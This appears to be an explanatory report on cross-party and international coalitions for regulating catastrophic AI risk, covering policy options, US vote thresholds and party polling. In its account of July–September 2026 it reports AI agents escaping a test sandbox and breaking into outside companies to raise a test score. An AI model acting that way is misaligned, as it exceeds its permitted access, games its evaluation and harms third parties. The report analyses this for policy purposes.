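# Cross-party and international coalitions on catastrophic AI risk

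## What is being asked for, and whose consent does it need?

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass death, a lasting loss of human control or human extinction. "Existential risk" covers only the last two. Researchers who take the risk seriously mostly argue that people could lose control of AI. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, and if that process speeds up enough, developers could build systems more capable than themselves whose aims they can neither inspect nor correct. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models (alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend). In September 2026 he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according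 to the International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that he saw a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", a figure repeated in an Associated Press report published by the Pittsburgh station WPXI. Both figures are personal judgements, because there are no past cases from which to calculate them.

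Doubters object that the argument concerns systems nobody has built and needs several forecasts to come true together: AI research automates itself, the gains compound instead of stalling for lack of chips or experiments, the resulting system has harmful aims, and people fail to notice or stop it in time. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the combined probability is about 6%; at 20% per step, it is below 0.2%. Believers reply that the steps make each other more likely and that companies are trying hard to bring about the first. But even Hubinger says that current models pose no extinction threat, and a doubter can fairly ask why a law should treat a forecast as a fact. In Congress, one senior Democrat told Andrew Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, that people who approach the lawmaker with such extreme predictions usually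 lose credibility.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. In the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, an executive order of 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" (the full text is in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the new name has the same scope as the existing legal definition of AI, so it includes ordinary software. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* warned of confusion with the scientists' older meaning. An official American "super intelligence"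 accord is therefore about AI in general. A voter who has learned the word from the White House could also mistake a bill to ban superintelligence, which is about machines that exceed human ability, for a ban on all AI.

### The demands, from weakest to strongest

The mildest demand is incident reporting, which would require a company to tell the government if its model broke out of a test or attacked someone else's computers. This would not slow development, and would do a developer little harm beyond embarrassment. It is meant to end the reliance on what companies choose to disclose. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants far stricter rules than this, complains that the public still lacks the full story of how a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) took over a research cluster at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

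In an outside audit, someone other than the developer does the checking. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants every frontier developer audited, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful. A one-off check before release may therefore come too late. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's, monitor the training process as well as the finished model, and report incidents. He cites the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unless the law attaches a consequence to an audit's findings, the company may carry on despite them.

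A bill by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers to build in a shutdown capability, or "kill switch", that a human can operate. The requirement is hard to oppose, but the switch helps only if somebody notices the trouble in time and the system still runs on machines the company controls. Requiring the capability also leaves open when to use it.

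Binding limits, meaning legally enforceable rules that can stop or slow the training or release of a model, begin with the conditional pause. People use the word "pause" for very different requests, and the difference lies mainly in what happens by default:

- Wiblin suggests that Congress could forbid companies to train more powerful models until they can protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft by the Chinese government. Work resumes once the company meets the condition.
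- Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with speed limits against full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors), on top of risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. Development goes on, more slowly. He calls an actual pause both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks safe development is possible.
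- Irreplaceable, a campaign group that took the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s as its model, wants all frontier development to halt. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a slow-moving Congress would then have time to write good law.

Unlike all of these, a ban on superintelligence has no condition that would lift it. Tom's Hardware reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed one, with a penalty comparable to the one for illegally developing nuclear weapons. A ban would be hard to apply because a regulator would have to recognise superintelligence before it exists. That probably means regulating a stand-in, such as the computing power used in training, and any stand-in will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. The ban's political appeal is its simplicity. Wiblin guesses that better-informed groups would rally around the slogan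 "ban superintelligence" after another shocking incident, since politicians would then need something they can explain in a sentence.

A treaty comes last because it needs the most consent, although it could require as little as sharing incident reports. The case for a treaty rests on competition. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, argues that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. On that view, a strict American law without foreign counterparts would mostly change who builds the most advanced AI first. Opponents of a treaty agree about the competition but argue that staying ahead is safer if a rival might cheat.

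### Votes in Washington

In the United States, most of these demands need an act of Congress. A bill passes the House of Representatives by simple majority, but a minority in the Senate can prolong debate indefinitely (a filibuster) unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. If both chambers pass the bill, the president can veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

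Trump opposes binding rules, and anything he opposes has to meet the higher threshold. By Wiblin's account, the Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 of the 435 House seats in the November 2026 elections. The table shows how far short that leaves them in the Congress that sits from January 2027, on the generous assumption that every Democrat votes yes.

| Route | Consent needed | Republican votes needed |
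|---|---|---|
| Law with the president's signature | House majority; 60 senators to end debate; the president | 4 senators |
| Law over a veto | Two thirds of both chambers | 11 senators and up to 40 representatives |
| Treaty | The president; two thirds of senators present | 11 senators, if all attend |
| Executive agreement | The president | None |

Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes. He sees signs of larger majorities, perhaps large enough to override a veto, for incident reporting, kill switches and whistleblower protection. He does not see similar support for rules that would slow development as much as he thinks necessary, and he expects that a bill written to win 67 senators today would lose most of its force. He is an advocate, but his estimate is less favorable than he would like, which is some reason to believe it.

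Congress has ways round a veto. It can attach AI provisions to bills that a president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill. Senators can hold up nominees, and committees can question company staff under oath without needing anyone's signature. States can also pass their own laws unless Congress pre-empts them with a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. The Associated Press found no agreement among lawmakers on whether Congress should do so.

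A treaty is harder in a way the table does not show, because it needs a willing president. Congress can pass a law over a president's veto, but no majority can make a president negotiate or sign a treaty, or ratify it once the Senate has consented. A treaty that restrains private companies would also very likely need an ordinary statute to give its terms force at home, and that statute would have to pass the House and overcome any filibuster in the Senate.

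Presidents can avoid the Senate by concluding an executive agreement, which may bind the country under international law, or by making a non-binding political promise. A middle form, common in trade, goes through both chambers of Congress like a bill. Acting alone, a president can promise only what the law already lets him do, such as share information, open a hotline, and tighten or relax export licences. That does not include creating a general ban on training large models.

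A president can undo what the previous one did alone. Barack Obama brought the United States into the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote; Trump took it out, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. AI policy has already been reversed once in this way. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet from June 2026, presents Trump's elimination of Biden's AI policies immediately on returning to office as an achievement. A president can also leave a treaty that the Senate approved, as George W. Bush did when he withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking Congress. The protection a Senate vote gives is mostly political. If a large share of the other party voted for an agreement, that party's next president has more trouble withdrawing from it. This is the main reason a treaty's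 supporters should want more than the minimum number of votes.

### The countries that count

The United States and China matter most because their companies build the frontier models, but they do not matter equally. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic, both American, dominate progress and that China is too far behind to overtake the West if the West slows down. If he is right, the United States could do a good deal without China's agreement, at least for a while. Amodei is more worried about China. He wants any slowdown to come with limits on the advanced chips and chip-making equipment that China can buy, and with stronger protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Theft matters a great deal here because a lead gives little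 extra time if a rival can copy the models, and Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already taking model weights from American companies.

Other states matter for what they supply. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. South Korean firms make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need, and Japan supplies much of the equipment and chemicals for the factories. The Gulf states, chiefly the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, offer capital and sites for data centres. These middle powers, meaning states other than the United States and China with influence over AI or its supply chain, could not produce a worldwide slowdown by themselves. But an agreement that tracked chips would need the chip-making states to cooperate, and if an agreement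 left out a country with money, electricity and a large stock of chips, developers could move there.

### July to September 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face (which hosts AI models and data for other developers) and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nobody had told them to attack those companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training, and later said the world might have to pace AI development.

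The behaviour in the break-in is on record, but how much it proves is debatable. Amodei concedes that it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He worries about a more capable swarm behaving the same way. In September he wrote that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, though that timeline is his guess.

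The "Pacing the Frontier" statement was published on 28 July, a week after the disclosure. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reported that its signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down AI development. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. CNN overstated the request by describing the statement as a call to slow AI development. OpenAI's reply was consistent with this request, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

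On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all" before 2030. The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have begun to vest, so he had no stake in talking up its value. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but in his interview with Madison Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he warned about the incentives: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Solender reported that within three days dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action, while the Republican leaders of the House gave no sign of treating the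 matter as pressing.

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" a few days later. He proposed starting with embedded evaluators, which Anthropic immediately committed to. Next would come common standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, partly with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The last step would be coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Some readers suspected that the proposal was marketing because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, though Coxon's resignation is harder to explain that way.

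The last step needs the consent of the US and Chinese governments, and both were unimpressed. According to Alberto, Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American hegemony. On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with Altman, Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and the chip designer Nvidia. It provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety.

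## Do voters of different parties disagree about AI risk?

A law that restrains AI companies needs Republican votes in the Senate, so the opinions of Republican voters matter more here than the national average. Republican voters support government action to keep AI under human control about as much as Democrats do. But they are less alarmed by the pace of development, more eager to compete with China and less willing to work with other governments.

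### Where the parties agree and where they part

The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. A similar share of adults said the same about protecting workers. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give high priority to economic growth and competing with countries like China, while Democrats were more likely to prioritise environmental harm.

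Some of the narrowest party gaps appear in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted on 10 and 11 June by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation. It found that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". It also found that 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. The second proposal goes much further than the first because, if written into law, it would be a binding limit on superintelligence.

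Questions about regulation in general give less consistent results. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. But in a Vanderbilt University poll released in March, slightly more Republicans (61%) than Democrats (56%) favoured regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). A likely reason is that Annenberg's question also asks people to judge the government, which in 2026 is Trump's. A Republican can want AI regulation and still think the president is doing about enough.

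Most Democrats and Republicans are concerned about AI, but the parties also differ in how strongly they feel. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were "very concerned" about AI. Including those who were "somewhat concerned," the figures were 89% and 78%.

A common argument against AI regulation, that strict rules would hand the lead to China, did worse in polls of voters than its prominence in Washington would suggest. The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in early April, and a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that Republicans were more opposed than Democrats, but that more Republicans still favoured the rules than opposed them. Napolitan News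 Service (2026) asked whether lightly regulated companies or strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead were the bigger risk. Republicans (48%) were slightly more likely than Democrats (42%) to pick the companies, though almost a quarter of all respondents were not sure. Republicans do differ from Democrats on measures aimed at rivals. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats backed export controls on AI, the widest party gap in that survey.

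Polls differ on how far the parties disagree about international cooperation. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports a Fox News poll from May in which six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. But *Common Ground 2026* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, found that 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans favoured an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs. Republican support was at least 63% in each of the competitive states and districts that the Program surveyed later.

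The two results can both be right. Fox made people choose between two approaches, while the Maryland researchers asked about one proposal on its own, in a type of survey that first informs respondents about the policy. A Republican who generally prefers American independence might still accept a treaty that also binds China. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a summary of focus groups held in July and August, partly supports this reading. Some conservative men in the groups feared that American rules would leave China unrestricted, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. The 78% is therefore better read as the share of Republicans who do not object in principle than as the share who would still support a treaty after their own party's leaders attacked it.

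The table gives the main results. The wording is shortened, and all dates are in 2026.

| Poll | Sample | Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labow for AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, randomly recruited panel | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters, opt-in web panels | The most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% |
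| Same survey | Same | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | 84% | 83% |
| Same survey | Same | Coordinate with allies on standards | 55% | 49% |
| Balara for Fox News, 15–18 May | 1,002 registered voters, drawn from the voter file | Protect the public interest before promoting innovation | 83% | 77% |
| Same survey | Same | Coordinate with other countries, not act independently | About 60% | About 40% |
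| Swartz for Change Research, 3–7 April | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead | Majority of all voters | More for than against |
| Quinnipiac University, 19–23 March | 1,397 adults, random phone numbers | "Very concerned" about AI | 49% | 28% |
| Napolitan News Service, 9–10 March | 1,000 registered voters, online | Light regulation is a bigger risk than losing the lead to China | 42% | 48% |
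| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 17 February–20 March | 1,330 adult citizens | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |
| Program for Public Consultation, 11–26 February | 2,509 adults, opt-in panels | International treaty on large-scale AI | 82% | 78% |

### Whom voters trust to handle it

Partisanship shows most clearly when a question names a party or a politician. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have handled eight issues better than he has. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, and the researchers took this as a sign that AI lacks established party lines. The gap is still very large for an issue on which the same voters want similar things.

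Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the government to regulate AI effectively, a reversal since 2024. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares two surveys that asked the same question. In 2024, under Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to do this. By February 2026, the figures were 61% for Republicans and 74% for Democrats. About six in ten people in each party also lacked confidence in the companies in 2024, but by 2026 the parties had diverged, with 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacking confidence. The Washington Times (2026) reports a similar change in the Axios Harris ranking of corporate reputations. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and is now 12 points higher. The gap for Anthropic, which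 had been in a public fight with the Trump administration, was one point.

Neither party has a secure lead on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported that a September New York Times/Siena poll found a small Republican advantage. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) had the Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%. An AP-NORC poll in the same month found that 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. The answer options probably explain part of the difference, since Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when respondents volunteered it. Democrats also led on all seven issues in the Quinnipiac poll, so their lead on AI may reflect the national mood more than anything they have proposed.

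### What the figures cannot show

Survey researchers have long known that some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, especially on subjects they have thought little about. The AI Policy Institute's highest figures come from questions that asked people whether they agreed with a statement. Between 82% and 86% agreed with its three statements about control, while between 59% and 78% favored federal oversight when asked about specific proposals or two competing approaches. The proposals differed as well as the format, so the whole drop cannot be attributed to people's readiness to agree. One of the three statements also combined two claims, that losing control of AI is a serious risk and that Congress should ensure it is addressed, so people who accepted only the first could not express their view accurately.

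The alternative offered can matter even more than the format. The institute asked voters about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Campaigners for and against a ban could each accurately quote one of these results. Similarly, support for a ban on local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when voters could instead choose a data centre with AI guardrails. Many people seem to choose a ban because they want the government to act, and to prefer a milder measure when one is offered. That makes it harder to turn the large majorities for "safety" into votes for a pause.

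A sponsor can influence a poll through the questions it asks and the results it highlights. The AI Policy Institute claimed in a chart heading that every oversight measure it tested had more than 65% support among Republicans. It left out government-led safety standards, which 61% of Republicans supported, and coordination with allies, which 49% supported, though it did publish the full wording and results. Polls by Fox News, which employs a Democratic and a Republican polling firm together, and AP-NORC, which has no stake in AI legislation, found the same broad preference for caution. The evidence for a cross-party majority therefore does not depend on the institute's polling, although the evidence that party gaps are very small partly does.

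Those small gaps are also imprecise. The institute's survey included only about 340 Republicans, and a five-point difference between groups of that size can easily be due to chance. Even large differences in one survey sometimes don't appear in another. The institute found that 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, against 73% of those 65 and older. In the AP-NORC poll, which asked about the speed of development, people under 30 were more concerned than older people.

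The biggest limit is that people can hold an opinion for years without voting on it. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said in a Newsweek webinar that AI came last among the reasons people gave for their vote in November 2026, at 1%. Adam Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that when the same respondents were asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, they named AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. In an NBC News poll that October, only 3% had named AI data centres as the country's most important issue.

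In exit polls, however, a majority of voters called data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Both findings can be true, because an issue can matter to most people but be the top concern of very few. Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours data centres, argues that anger about them added to a wider anger about prices. It also reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not, perhaps because their Republican opponents had also turned against data centres.

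Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise reports big majorities against building one nearby. But none of this measures fear of losing control of AI, and voters complained mainly about electricity bills, water and the local environment. Catastrophic-risk campaigners could use this hostility to seek support from both parties, but cheaper electricity or a better site could satisfy many of these voters without making any model safer.

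The polls suggest that a Republican senator could support an off switch or incident reporting without offending many voters at home, but they are much weaker evidence that a senator who blocked such a bill would lose their seat.

### Which arguments and messengers persuade

Engagious, a research firm, ran dial tests of messages with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to a script, to show how much they approved of each passage. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, they heard that they should worry about catastrophic risk because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Republicans now view AI companies more warmly, but this evidently did not extend to the companies' warnings about their own product.

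For the second round, in August, the firm replaced the three executives with a plain account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" with both liberals and conservatives. A real case now supported what had sounded like fearmongering in July, and the story reminded participants of films such as *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

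This is suggestive but not a controlled experiment, because the second script also changed other things. For example, it admitted that the subject sounds like science fiction, which may have brought those films to mind. Engagious published no group sizes or scores. It also judged the arguments in the opposing, optimistic script to be weak, so the groups never heard the best case against regulation. The finding is still plausible, and it gives campaigners a reason to start with what happened and leave out the famous names.

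In the first round, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. The package recommended after the research includes government testing, incident reporting, a kill switch, stronger chip export controls, state laws if Congress does nothing, and more local say over data centres. Members of a coalition for these measures would not need to agree on how likely disaster is, though they might if the package included a pause, which it does not. Conservatives responded better to specific measures than to "more regulation" because they distrust bureaucracy. Some liberals also had doubts about enforcement, and one woman asked who would regulate the regulators.

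The AI Policy Institute's figures give only partial support to the common advice to present AI risk to Republicans as a matter of national security. National-security testing of the most capable models was supported by 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats, so the label does appeal more to the right. But 72% of each party supported mandatory safety testing before release, so the security version had less support in both parties, especially among Democrats. The two questions described somewhat different proposals and the institute did not design them to test framing, so an experiment that did could produce a different result.

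Arguments about jobs work well with voters in both parties, but Democrats are more likely to worry about their own jobs. In the Annenberg survey, 50% of employed Democrats feared losing work or hours to AI, compared with 32% of employed Republicans. The Engagious script started with jobs, harm to children and other current problems before moving on to catastrophe. Neither Engagious nor the pollsters above report testing a religious argument, so their results don't show whether churches could help persuade conservatives.

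People who campaign against biased algorithms, misinformation or job losses have argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms already happening. If they are right, campaigners on the two issues are rivals and would make poor coalition partners. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

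Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently, and in the first experiment it rose slightly. In the second, participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third, larger experiment found no such drop. Every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely.

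So there is little sign that ordinary readers have a limited amount of worry to divide among risks. Legislatures do have limited time, though, and funders have limited money, and experiments that show people five headlines cannot measure how these would be divided. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, makes the same point about funding, expertise and regulatory attention. The experiments also date from the first half of 2024, when existential risk was a forecast with no incident like the Hugging Face break-in to illustrate it.

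### Opinion in other countries

The best recent cross-country comparison comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, who surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal randomly combined three features: whether it put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Randomizing the features let the researchers estimate how much each one affected people's choices. Having to choose also kept respondents from agreeing with everything, which is the main weakness of agree/disagree questions.

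Safety had by far the largest effect on which proposals people chose. Across the seven countries, they chose a safety-first proposal 12 percentage points more often than an innovation-first one. They also preferred government control and international rules to the alternatives, but by only about a quarter as much. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. People in China also chose safety-first proposals more often, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

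People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. This is awkward for a treaty, because China and the United States matter most to an agreement. The American result fits the even split in Fox's poll and suggests that a president who negotiated a treaty would be neither following nor defying a public demand. The survey doesn't show how far Chinese opinion would constrain the Chinese government, and answers to an online survey in China may be guarded.

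Respondents judged rules for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and they preferred international rules more strongly for warfare than for the other two. The study did not cover loss of control or limits on training frontier models. If people see those dangers as closer to warfare than to workplace AI, they may be more willing to accept international rules than the averages suggest, but this is a guess.

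In pooled data from seven countries, left–right ideology made no difference to which kind of rules people preferred. This is encouraging for anyone trying to keep the issue out of party conflict, but the countries have very different party systems, and the result does not show that American partisanship is harmless. How strongly people prioritized safety depended much more on how risky and unpredictable they thought AI was.

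The researchers also compared elites with everyone else, defining elites as people with high education, a high income and a managerial or professional job. Elites also prioritized safety over innovation, but less strongly than others did, and they more strongly preferred government control to company control. The two groups did not differ significantly on whether rules should be national or international. If officials think like other elites, they will tend to give innovation more weight than their voters do, but a difference in views on international rules would not explain a reluctance to sign a treaty. The comparison was exploratory, and few of the people it counted as elites will vote on a bill or negotiate with a foreign government.

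## Can AI catastrophic risk stay a non-partisan issue?

AI catastrophic risk will probably stay only partly non-partisan. Democratic and Republican voters still hold similar beliefs about the danger, but their politicians have begun to disagree about how to address it. Since the November 2026 elections, most prominent demands for binding limits have come from Democrats, while a Republican president has said he is wholly in favour of AI. Advocates worry about the precedent of climate change, because action on it also had support in both parties at first.

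### How an issue acquires sides

Most voters have no settled view on a new technical subject, but they know which politicians they trust. When a party's leaders take a position, they signal to the party's voters which side is theirs (an elite cue). People can also reject an idea because the other party's leaders support it. Politicians who disagree with their own party then struggle in primary elections, where the most committed members vote, and many give up, lose or stop speaking out. Voters then hear one message from each party, which keeps them divided.

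Voters don't start to divide along party lines until party leaders disagree. If both parties' leaders say much the same thing about a subject, or ignore it, voters have no cue to follow, and opinion can stay similar across parties for years without anyone working to keep it that way. The small party gaps in AI polls may therefore show only that leaders have not yet given voters conflicting cues.

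A second process, proposed by Campbell and Kay (2014) in *Solution Aversion*, is that people who dislike the usual solution to a problem come to doubt the problem itself. In their best-known experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, along with a proposed policy. When the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much. When it relied on the free market, for example through new green technology, 55% did. The policy made no difference to Democrats. But a similar effect appeared on the left when the subject was guns. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of violent break-ins if the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

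These figures come from Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), a press release that reports samples of 120 to 188 people. Probably only a few dozen Republicans read each version, since the samples were divided by party and by policy, and the researchers called for larger samples. Some participants may also have answered in protest against a policy they disliked, without changing their minds about the climate. The effect is plausible, but a gap of 33 points is probably an overestimate.

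If solution aversion applies to AI, a campaign that opens by calling for a new federal agency and a halt to development would make some conservatives less willing to believe in the danger. Remedies that suit conservative values, such as letting victims sue developers or keeping advanced chips from China, should have less of this effect.

### Four partisan triggers

The most direct research on how AI becomes partisan comes from Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They looked for partisan triggers, meaning features of a proposal or debate that set off existing party divisions, and they describe four:

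- Problem definition is what people say is wrong. Lawmakers who agree that software is too secretive may split along party lines once someone calls it racially biased.
- Policy tools are what a law would make people do. A duty to inform customers asks much less of a conservative than a regulator with power to forbid a product.
- Stakeholders are the people and organisations who argue for and against a measure. Legislators notice whether a bill's supporters are their own party's usual friends.
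- The policy field is the area of politics to which the issue gets attached, such as policing, schools or insurance. Each brings its own party positions.

A new issue can fit into several fields, so advocates have some choice. Jacobson and her colleagues call this choice "subsystem shopping".

A survey emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 drew answers from 129 offices in 44 states. The legislators agreed on general questions. Some 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. They disagreed more about methods, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans choosing formal government regulation. Republicans were about 31 points less willing to expand the government's own expertise in AI and gave much more weight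 to the views of private companies. Both parties were about equally willing to hear from academics on specific questions.

The researchers then did four case studies on how AI laws passed in three states. The Illinois case covers two votes, which the table shows separately.

| State and year | What the law did | Party split | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened to the public the workings of software that rates defendants before trial | None; the vote was unanimous | Sponsors dropped a requirement to prove the software free of bias and argued for transparency |
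| Illinois, 2019 | Made employers notify applicants, and get their consent, before AI reviews a video interview | Support from both parties | A mild duty that resembled ordinary privacy protection |
| Illinois, 2021 | Made employers report applicants' race if AI alone decided who got an interview | Some Republicans opposed | A reporting burden on business, and a focus on race |
| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their systems for discrimination | Party-line vote | Civil rights and consumer groups faced the insurance industry |
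| Colorado, 2022 | Paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and schools | Some Republicans in favour | Six academics spoke or wrote in support, and the bill covered schools as well as police |

The 2022 Colorado law is the most interesting one for anyone who wants binding limits on AI, because it won Republican votes even though it included a pause, which is a strong tool. The companies that sold the technology had little lobbying experience, and the police were divided. In Idaho, an industry pushed for regulation. Bail bond companies stood to lose business if courts used software to release more defendants without bail, and their trade association helped draft the bill. Republicans who listen closely to business can support a restriction when an established business feels threatened by AI.

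Dropping a divisive aim has a drawback, though. Idaho's law passed without the bias protection that had been one of its original purposes. Jacobson and her colleagues also warn of "pseudo-consensus", in which both parties support a mild rule for opposite reasons. A Democrat may see the rule as a first step toward further regulation, which a Republican may hope it will prevent.

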